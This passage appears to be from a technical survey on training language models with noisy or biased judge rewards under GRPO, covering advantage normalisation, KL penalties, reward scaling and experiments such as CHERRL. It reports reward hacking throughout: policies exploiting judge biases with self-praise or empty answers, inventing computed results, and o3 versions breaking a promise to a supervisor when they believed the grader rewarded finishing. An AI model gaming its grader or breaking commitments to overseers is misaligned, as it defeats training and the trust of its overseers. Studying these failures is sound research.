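One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This is surprising because a reward unrelated to the response has a J of 0 and should teach the model nothing. The model may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the same model on freshly generated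 calculations. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random and wrong rewards produced little or no improvement. So a small loss on MATH-500 under noisy rewards is weak evidence that this model, and perhaps related ones, can tolerate noise.

The algorithm's settings also matter. Losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* range from 0.2 to 30.7 points across models and noise levels. The largest is for Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1, a much noisier signal than most other experiments used. The smallest is for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 52.6% on a mathematics benchmark at a J of 0.3 but 51.0% at the less noisy 0.7. More noise is unlikely to have raised the score, so differences of a point or two in this experiment are probably due to chance.

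These runs also omitted the usual clipping of large updates. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it raised accuracy under noisy training by about six points in a short test. Clipping limits the damage from a single wrong verdict with a large advantage, so part of the reported loss of accuracy may come from omitting it. But clipping cannot restore the signal that noise shrinks, and El Mansouri and colleagues found that their correction for known error rates still helped when clipping was used.

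### Wrong answer keys are a different problem

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the idea that this kind of training tolerates noise. They mainly criticise an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly when trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. They checked 20 of these keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent expression. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, they removed 16.4% of the data.

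After training on the remaining keys, which really were wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other mathematics competitions than it did after clean training. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The criticism may also apply to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which builds its wrong keys from answers that an automatic checker rejected.

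Contamination cannot explain the results of Lv and colleagues, because inverting a reward doesn't depend on finding a wrong answer. Zhu and Kang instead object to that experiment because practical checkers are usually deterministic and don't flip verdicts at random. This is a fair point about answer keys. If a key is wrong, every correct response fails and one particular wrong answer passes, so J is negative for that question each time it appears, which is bias in the terms used here. A language-model judge that samples its verdicts also has random noise, and random flips are a reasonable model of that noise.

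"Destructive" is also a strong word for the measured losses. With half the answer keys wrong, several variants of GRPO finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. Randomly flipping half the rewards would have left no signal, but a wrong key does less harm because it accepts only one wrong answer and still rejects the others.

When Zhu and Kang used random integers as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, although under the simple theory the model should learn nothing from such keys on average. Chance matches may be the cause. If one response in a group of 16 passes by luck, its advantage is 3.87, which strongly reinforces whatever it contained. A J near 0 may therefore be harmful, particularly when passes are rare.

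Another experiment in the same paper tested errors that people had made. In a random sample of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, 372 had to be corrected. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Such errors are the same on every pass through the data, so longer training would not average them out.

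### Evidence from real judges

Two of these papers replace the injected errors with errors made by a model. Plesner and colleagues had language models read the code and predict whether each unit test would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Random noise would not normally produce that divergence. It looks more like the policy learned to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes. They did one training run per judge.

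El Mansouri and colleagues used trained reward models and converted their scores to pass or fail. They estimated J at 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM and 0.46 for a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama-based reward model trained the better policy both times, by 72.6% to 70.9% for Qwen3-0.6B and by 64.0% to 52.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, although the model with the higher J should have done so. Part of the reason may be that they estimated the error rates on correct solutions and artificially damaged ones, and the damaged ones may not resemble the policy's own mistakes. A real reward model's errors also depend on more than whether a solution is correct, contrary to the assumption behind J.

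None of these experiments adds random noise to a real judge's graded scores. The closest is a demonstration by Plesner and colleagues that adds noise to the values of a two-dimensional mathematical function and uses no language model. A direct test would keep the judge fixed, add noise of known variance to its scores, and compare policies trained identically except for the noise. The factor of 0.71 for equal signal and noise is a calculation about the average update. Without a direct test, it is unknown how much this reduction lowers the trained model's final quality.

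## When does training amplify a judge's bias?

A judge's bias can build up over a training run because it keeps favouring the same kind of answer, but only if it shifts the scores of some responses to a prompt more than others.

Subtracting the group's mean in GRPO cancels any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, as in the earlier example of eight answers. This holds even if the size of the error varies between prompts. A judge that marks every answer to a legal question two points too low does not harm training on legal questions, unless this pushes many scores to the bottom of the scale.

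Suppose instead that the judge adds a bonus b only to responses with a certain feature, such as a friendly closing line, and that a share f of the group has it. The mean rises by f·b. A response with the feature gains (1 − f)·b relative to the mean, and a response without it loses f·b. If two of eight responses get a one-point bonus, they gain 0.75 and the other six lose 0.25. The average push towards the feature, taken over the whole group, is

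f(1 − f) · b.

The bias's push toward a feature is zero when no response has the feature, because training cannot reinforce what the policy never writes, and when every response has it, because they all get the same bonus. Between these extremes, each update makes the feature more common, which strengthens the next push until half of the responses have the feature.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so a tiny bonus can produce a large advantage. If a judge would score eight responses equally but gives one of them a bonus, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the bonus is 0.01 or 1. A slight preference therefore has the most effect when the judge would otherwise give the responses equal scores.

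### How far can a small bonus carry a feature?

The KL penalty limits how far a bias can move the policy, and for an idealised policy one can calculate the limit. Take a single prompt. Adding a little probability to response y changes the penalised objective at the rate

r(y) − β · [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1],

where π is the policy's probability and π_ref the reference model's. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability from a low-rate response to a high-rate one would still help. Solving for π gives a standard result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in the same way:

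π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to every reward multiplies every term by the same amount, and Z removes it. A bonus b for one feature multiplies only the responses that have the feature. If the feature is otherwise neutral, meaning that responses with and without it earn the same rewards apart from the bonus, then

new odds of the feature = old odds · exp(b/β).

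For example, if the reward runs from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.05 is worth about half a point on a ten-point scale. With a β of 0.02, that bonus multiplies the feature's odds by exp(2.5), or 12.2. A feature found in 5% of the reference model's responses has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 12.2 gives 0.64, which corresponds to 39% of responses. At the same β, a bonus of 0.01 would raise the feature to only 8% of responses, and a bonus of 0.1 would raise it to 89%.

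Training can suppress a feature even when the judge is biased towards it. If the feature also makes answers worse, and the judge deducts d for that, b − d replaces the bonus b in the formula. With a bonus of 0.05 and a deduction of 0.08, the feature's frequency would fall from 5% to about 1%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact condition for features that are not neutral. The paper studies sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, but its theorem holds for any feature and any fixed reward. Training amplifies a feature if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the reference model's responses with the feature than among those without it. When the penalty is strong (large β), this amounts to comparing average rewards. When it is weak, the few highest-scoring responses dominate the average of exp(r/β). Suppose that responses without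 a feature all earn 0.5, while 99% of those with it earn 0.4 and the remaining 1% earn 1. The feature lowers the average reward, and at a β of 1 training makes it rarer. At a β of 0.02, almost all responses end up with it. Comparing a judge's average scores before training could therefore miss a bias that training would amplify.

The calculation describes where training would settle but not how long that takes, and most runs stop earlier. It also uses the reward after any rescaling. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, so in a group where that is 0.1, a bonus of 0.05 becomes 0.5, and the 39% in the example is too low for GRPO. Without a KL penalty, an otherwise neutral feature with any bonus would eventually appear in every response.

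### An injected bias of known size

In ordinary training, nobody knows b, and several biases act at once. Wang and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL to get around this. One judge scores each response against a rubric. A second judge checks only whether the response has a chosen feature. The reward is the first judge's score plus a bonus if the second judge finds the feature:

reward = clean score + α · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

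The clean score comes from a real language-model judge that makes errors of its own, but it contains no added bonus, so it can stand in for true quality. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges and set the bonus, α, to 0.5. They tested four features: particular words, warm phrases, praise of the response itself and a fixed structure. They applied the bonus to each feature in one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench.

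They counted reward hacking as starting at the step where the average reward had diverged from the average clean score and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds for these two conditions and took the step that came up most often. The test scores in the table are from IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, for models trained on VerInstruct, and from HealthBench itself for models trained on HealthBench.

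| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | No bonus | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Warm phrases | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | No bonus | – | – | 47.4 |
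| HealthBench | Warm phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | Never | – | – |

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three hacked policies trained on VerInstruct ended up worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, two of the three kept a small part of the gain from training, and the policy that learned self-praise scored below the untrained model.

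Results were less clear on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The VerInstruct policy that praised itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same habits. If so, evaluating a policy with another language model can hide the damage.

### Discoverability and exploitability

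Wang and colleagues separate how soon training finds a bias (discoverability) from how quickly the feature then spreads (exploitability).

They explain discoverability with the odds ratio in the table. This is the feature's odds among successful responses, those with a clean score above 0.5, divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. It is calculated over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about as common in good responses as in bad ones, while 0.53 means its odds in good responses are about half its odds in bad ones. Within each dataset, features with lower ratios took longer to take hold, probably because learning to do the task well makes such a feature less common while the bonus makes it more common.

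The evidence for this is thin, with only three hacked runs per dataset, and further runs with other bonus sizes fit less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. At a bonus of 0.3, the fixed structure on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.88, and hacking began at step 316. The particular words on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.79, but hacking began much earlier, at step 133. At a bonus of 1.0, the run with the lower ratio also started hacking earlier. These comparisons cross datasets, which may differ in other ways, but they show that the ratio alone cannot predict when hacking starts.

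Self-praise took hold last on both datasets, yet it produced the lowest test score on both. Its low odds ratio may explain both results, because a feature associated with poor answers spreads slowly but lowers quality more once it does spread.

Wang and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no hacking because the features were too rare. Instruction-following answers seldom contain warm phrases, and medical answers seldom have the fixed structure. This agrees with the factor f(1 − f). A feature in 1% of responses appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and a bonus for it has no effect in the other 92%. With longer training, the models might still have learned to exploit these biases.

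How easily a policy can exploit a judge's bias seems to depend on the policy's skill. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the favored feature grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. It grew less in the sixth, where the feature was a fixed structure. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three. A more capable policy might therefore exploit some biases that a small model cannot, though CHERRL has tested only one policy.

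These onsets are easy to see only because CHERRL records the clean score separately. Wang and colleagues gave an auditing agent the training logs without the clean scores. The agent detected hacking in all six hacked runs and dated the onset to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each checkpoint in isolation, missed three of the six. The test didn't include runs without hacking, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.

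### Does a moderate bias do less?

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The table gives the onset and the steps at which the feature first reached certain shares of the top-scoring responses.

| Bonus | HealthBench, particular words: onset | 20% | 60% | VerInstruct, fixed structure: onset | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 168 | 316 | 171 | 311 |
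| 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 111 | 301 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 262 | 169 | 312 |

A smaller bonus delayed hacking in the HealthBench runs but did not prevent it. Hacking also spread a little more slowly with the smaller bonus, taking 29 steps to rise from 20% to 60% at a bonus of 0.3 and about 20 steps at the larger sizes.

On VerInstruct, the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast the structure spread. A larger bonus moved the onset from step 316 to step 262, but this may partly reflect how onset is defined, because with a larger bonus, fewer hacked responses are needed to produce the required gap between reward and clean score. The small effect is probably explained in part by GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Once the bonus causes most of the spread in those rewards, raising it further barely changes the advantages.

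This is the most direct evidence on the size of a judge's bias, and it gives little reason to think that halving a large bias will make training safe. However, it doesn't cover small biases. Even a bonus of 0.3 is almost a third of the clean score's full range, or about three points out of ten. Nobody has run the same experiment with a bonus of 0.05, where the formula suggests the outcome would depend heavily on β and on how much the judge's other scores vary.

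### Delay, plateau or collapse

A bias can slow learning, stop it early or erase abilities the policy already had. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced all three outcomes with an automatic arithmetic checker, not a language-model judge. The study used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. The models initially answered about 20% of problems correctly. The checker was accurate except for one deliberate fault, such as passing any response that contained a certain word, even if the answer was wrong.

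With an accurate checker, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker passed half of all wrong answers at random, accuracy fell only to 82.2%. When it always passed responses that opened with a particular polite word, accuracy stopped at 64.3%. When the favoured word was associated with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6%. OLMo3-7B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 93.5%, 87.4%, 54.3% and 2.0% in the same four conditions.

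The two words had such different effects because the policy also learned the kind of answer that followed each one. The polite opening led to ordinary working, which was often correct, but the programming word led the policy to write code it could not run and then invent the result.

Egashira and colleagues measured this link between a trigger and true quality as "conditional advantage". They computed each response's advantage using an accurate checker, then averaged it over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those responses are, on average, better than other responses to the same prompt. They trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger in each run. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

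| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with good answers spread even when they were fairly rare at first, because training on correct answers promoted them too, and accuracy then levelled off. Phrases that went with bad answers caused collapse if they were common at the start and mostly faded if they were rare. A plausible reason is that a correct answer and a response with the trigger both earn full marks, so whichever appears more often early on gets more reinforcement. "Rare" and "common" are relative here, since every phrase started in 5% to 15% of responses. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote the programming word in training was unaffected by the judge's bias toward it.

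Each phrase had only one run, so individual data points may be partly due to chance. The broader pattern is better supported. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model, and the polite word again led to a plateau and the programming word to collapse.

A checker's average error rate before training predicted the quality of the trained model poorly. One faulty checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value, while another accepted near misses on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but trained worse models, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. When the fault depended on response length, the policy had difficulty triggering it, and the fault usually only delayed learning. Accuracy levelled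 off more clearly when the favoured length was close to the policy's usual length.

Faults that reject correct answers were generally less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid triggering them. In an extreme case, the checker marked every English response wrong. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic after a delay. Its true accuracy recovered, but the change of language would matter to its users.

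Unlike most judge biases, these planted faults give full marks to any response containing the trigger, so once every response contains it, all rewards are equal and learning stops. A judge that adds a bonus to a graded score could still separate good responses from bad ones at that point, unless the scores have reached the top of the scale. CHERRL used such a bonus, yet its clean scores stalled or fell after hacking began. The policy may have needed more time to resume learning, or the features that earned the bonus may have lowered quality.

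Egashira and colleagues also weakened the fault, so that the programming word earned a pass only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word, and accuracy came close to that of normal training. At that rate, a wrong answer with the word earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1. These results are more encouraging than CHERRL's for smaller bonuses. The difference may be that solving an arithmetic problem correctly is a clearly better way to earn the reward, whereas a policy can easily add a warm phrase to a medical answer.

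Another experiment alternated the faulty checker with an accurate one. When one step in ten used the accurate checker, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then passed every answer, so its error cancelled within each group and the learning signal came from the accurate checker.

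### Biases that nobody planted

In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI (2026) traced its released models' odd use of creature words such as "goblin" to a biased reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Because the comparison is between outputs for the same task, it isolates the kind of score difference that remains when an algorithm subtracts a group's mean.

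The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also grew in outputs without it, at nearly the same relative rate. Biased scores for one kind of prompt can therefore affect answers to others. Part of the later growth probably came from reusing the models' own outputs as training examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model computed this reward, so the case is only suggestive evidence about language-model judges.

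Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs in which a language-model judge graded mathematics as pass or fail. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge passed. This behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse, so whether a policy learns to exploit such a weakness can depend on chance.

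Natural errors do not always grow. In another study in the same survey, incomplete unit tests passed some wrong programs, but the amount of wrongly passed code did not increase over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

### Policies that anticipate the grader

In the cases discussed so far, a policy could find a bias only by producing the favoured feature by chance. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give evidence that a policy may also act on what it believes the grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty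 and the leadership values finishing the task.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's supposed coding style preferences more closely, though the increase was small or uncertain on some.

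The documents concerned automatic graders for code, and Højmark and colleagues did not then train the models under a biased judge. If the tendency carries over to that setting, the rarity of a favoured feature would offer less protection than CHERRL suggests. A policy that had formed a correct belief about the judge's bias could produce the feature deliberately, even if it had almost never written it before.

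## What changes when the reward is multiplied or shifted?

A judge that rates answers from 0 to 10 in whole points has eleven grades. Dividing its scores by 10 gives rewards from 0 to 1 but leaves the number of grades unchanged. That number limits how finely the judge can distinguish answers. Dividing the scores changes only the size of the rewards, and whether that matters depends on the update rule.

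In GRPO it mostly doesn't. Suppose a developer replaces every reward r_i in a group with c·r_i + d, where c is positive. The group's mean becomes c·mean(r) + d and its standard deviation becomes c·std(r), so the new advantage is

(c·r_i + d − c·mean(r) − d) / (c·std(r)) = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r) = A_i.

The values of c and d can even differ from prompt to prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained policies under several judges, they divided some 1-to-5 ratings by 5, which gives rewards from 0.2 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, but the two ranges are equivalent under GRPO.

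One small exception arises because programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001. For a group with a standard deviation of 0.33, this constant shrinks the advantages by 0.03%. If the rewards were first divided by 1,000, the same constant would shrink the advantages by 23%.

### Rules that respond to scale

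*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which does not divide by the standard deviation. It also does not divide each response's loss by the response's length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists other methods that do not divide by the standard deviation, such as GPG and AAPO. The table compares five rules and omits the KL penalty.

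| Rule | Calculation | All rewards multiplied by 10 | 5 added to all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Subtract group mean, divide by group standard deviation | No change | No change |
| Dr. GRPO | Subtract group mean | Advantages grow tenfold | No change |
| Batch scaling | Subtract group mean, divide by the standard deviation across the batch | No change | No change |
| MaxRL | Subtract group mean, then divide by it | No change | Advantages shrink |
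| PPO | Subtract a second network's prediction | Advantages grow tenfold once the network adapts | Advantages too high until the network adapts |

Batch scaling cancels a factor only if the same factor applies to every prompt. If the judge uses a narrower range for legal questions than for poems, the legal questions still get smaller advantages.

MaxRL, one of the variants tested in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), gives an answer that scored 8 an advantage of 1/7 when the group's mean score is 7. If the developer numbers the same grades from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the advantage becomes 1/6.

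After an upward shift, the predictions of PPO's critic network are too low for every response, so PPO raises the probability of even poor responses until the critic adjusts. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies the advantages by 10 and the critic's squared error by 100. Many programs standardise the advantages across the batch, which removes their factor of 10, but the critic must still relearn its predictions.

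The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale. On a scale ten times as large, Thomson's minimum gap of 0.10 between paired factuality scores would keep many pairs that it was meant to remove. Liu and colleagues avoid this by setting their limit on disagreement between judges as a share of the rating range. A limit of 30% means 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and 2.7 points on one from 1 to 10. When disagreement about a response exceeds the limit, they give that response the group's mean reward, so its advantage is zero on any scale, whereas a reward of 0 would have marked it as the worst answer in the group.

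Scale matters when a developer adds rewards with different ranges, even in GRPO, which standardises only the total. For example, a length penalty of up to 0.2 can cancel a fifth of the range of a judge score between 0 and 1. If the score ran from 0 to 10, the same penalty could cancel only a fiftieth. One remedy is to standardise each reward separately before adding them.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a quality reward r by a diversity reward v instead of adding them. Multiplying r by a constant therefore scales the whole product, and GRPO would cancel that scaling. It would not cancel a constant d added to r, because (r + d)·v equals r·v + d·v, and d·v is an extra bonus for diversity.

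### Reward scale as KL strength

The KL penalty is another term with its own scale. If every reward grows by a factor of c, the quantity to maximise becomes

c · average reward − β · KL = c · [average reward − (β/c) · KL].

The c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by c therefore has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c, a relation that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses to define the penalty's relative strength. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) writes the penalty as part of the reward:

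r + β · log(π_ref / π).

Rescaling the judge's score changes only the first term.

Moving from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-10 scale while keeping β at 0.02 gives the same optimum as lowering β to 0.002 on the old scale. In the earlier example, which also used a β of 0.02, a bonus of half a point out of ten raised a neutral feature from 5% of responses to 39%. On the new scale, the judge is no more biased and has no more grades, but the bonus is 0.5 instead of 0.05, so b/β is 25 instead of 2.5. The feature's odds grow by a factor of about 72 billion instead of 12, and the idealised policy includes it in practically every response. Raising β to 0.2 would bring the figure back to 39%.

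This applies to Dr. GRPO and other rules that keep the reward's scale. Standard GRPO weighs the penalty against standardised rewards, so a tenfold increase has no effect. Measured against the original rewards, the penalty's strength is β multiplied by the group's standard deviation, as the formula for final accuracy in El Mansouri and colleagues implies. With a β of 0.04, a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets an effective β of 0.004, and a group with 0.02 gets 0.0008. Groups with nearly tied scores therefore have the weakest pull towards the reference model, although noise can most easily decide their order. (If a program subtracts the KL charge from the reward before standardising, the two again form a sum, and the reward scale matters.)

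### What the optimiser does with larger rewards

In a rule without the division or a penalty, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the gradient ten times as large. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change computed from the training data. Plain gradient ascent would take steps ten times as long. But most language-model training uses Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a factor that applies from the start of training cancels almost completely.

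If the reward's scale changes partway through a run, Adam takes time to cancel the change because its average of squared gradients adapts slowly. With Adam's standard settings and an otherwise steady gradient, a tenfold increase in scale makes the steps about five times as long within ten updates. They are still about 25% too long after a thousand.

Gradient clipping limits such jumps by shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit, often 1. It is separate from the rule that limits changes in token probabilities. Clipping can also erase differences in size between gradients. With a limit of 1, two batches with gradients of length 0.2 and 0.5 pass through unchanged. If both gradients grow tenfold, to 2 and 5, clipping shortens both to 1, so the second batch no longer counts for more than the first.

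Adam and clipping act after the program has added up the contributions of all the prompts in a batch, so they can't correct the balance between prompts or between the reward and the KL penalty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the advantage of a single correct response nearly three times smaller in a group of eight, and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. Adam can offset an overall reduction in size, but not the change in the groups' relative weights.

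### The cost of ignoring scale

Suppose a judge scores eight equally good responses and gives seven of them a 6 and one, by chance, a 7. The mean is 6.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the response that scored 7 gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.875 and −0.125.

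In another group, seven responses earn a 2 and an excellent one earns a 9. GRPO again produces +2.65 and −0.38, because these scores are a stretched and shifted copy of the first group's. Without the division by the standard deviation, the excellent response gets +6.125, seven times as much as the lucky response in the first group.

GRPO's division changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) splits each response's distance from the group mean into a true gap and a judge error. If the errors are normally distributed, a response one standard deviation better than average gets a positive advantage about 84% of the time when noise and true differences are equally large, and 60% of the time when the noise is four times as large. GRPO gives these near-random comparisons as much total weight as reliable ones.

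For example, take a batch with two groups and a judge whose noise has a variance of 0.25. True quality has a variance of 4 in the first group and 0 in the second. After the division, noise makes up 6% of the variance in the first group's advantages and all of it in the second's. The division gives both groups the same total variance, so noise makes up 53% of the variance across the batch. Without the division, it would make up 11%. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single prompt. With a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error of GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

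The division is useful when small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. A careful judge might use only 7 and 8 for legal answers but everything from 2 to 9 for poems. Without the division, the poems would dominate the update even if the judge ranked the legal answers just as well.

### Does dropping the division help?

Most comparisons use pass/fail rewards, where the choice matters less. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), these three popular rules differ only in how they treat the group's standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero, so DAPO would keep the group with one lucky 7. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that dividing by it therefore changes the relative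 weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Scores from 1 to 10 allow a much wider range of standard deviations.

Accuracy changed little in the experiments with pass/fail rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and found that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter but left performance about the same. The answers probably became shorter because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a model with about a billion parameters scored 52.9% and 54.4% on GSM8K in two short runs with Dr. GRPO, compared with 52.6% in one run with GRPO. The gap between the methods is no larger than the spread between runs.

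In a test closer to judge-based training, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 user prompts, using a reward model that returns a graded score. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' answers with a baseline's.

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 68.1% |
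| Quality × variety of phrases | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% |
| Quality × variety of phrases | No | 53.8% | 71.9% |
| Quality × variety of meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% |
| Quality × variety of meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% |

Five of the six comparisons favour dropping the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less amplification of noise, and they found little effect with pass/fail rewards in mathematics. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. They didn't measure the noise, and a reward model's errors are mostly fixed. Dropping the division also changes the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty, so a fairer test would adjust β to compensate.

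Evidence on fractional rewards is mixed. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music, using people's replies on Reddit as the reward. In one version, the reward for a title was the share of people who had named it. A title named by one of 40 people received 0.025, but if it was the only hit in its group, GRPO gave it the same advantage as a title all 40 had named. A Llama-3.2-3B run with this reward became unstable, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. But with a control on length, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally, and dividing by the group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's. With pass/fail rewards from one person at a time, group scaling did better in six of ten settings and batch scaling in four. Averages of repeated judge scores are also fractional, so they could be amplified in the same extreme way,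 but this is not inevitable.

Dividing by the spread of scores within a group can also change the policy's target. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using a score whose expected value is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, but the scores within a group spread twice as widely when it doesn't happen. The division halves the weight of those cases from 0.3 to 0.15, so the target moves from 70% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or 82%. In their tests, the division made the forecast probabilities worse but had little effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

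Rewards that depend on the other responses in a group can have a similar problem. With a diversity bonus and groups of four, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) predicts that the division lowers the final probability of one of two answers from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained 9-billion-parameter policy reached 0.695. A judge that scores several responses together also produces group-dependent rewards, though the size of any shift would depend on how it scores them. None of these comparisons trains on scores from a prompted judge, so the best choice for that setting is uncertain.

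### When the judge gives nearly everything the same score

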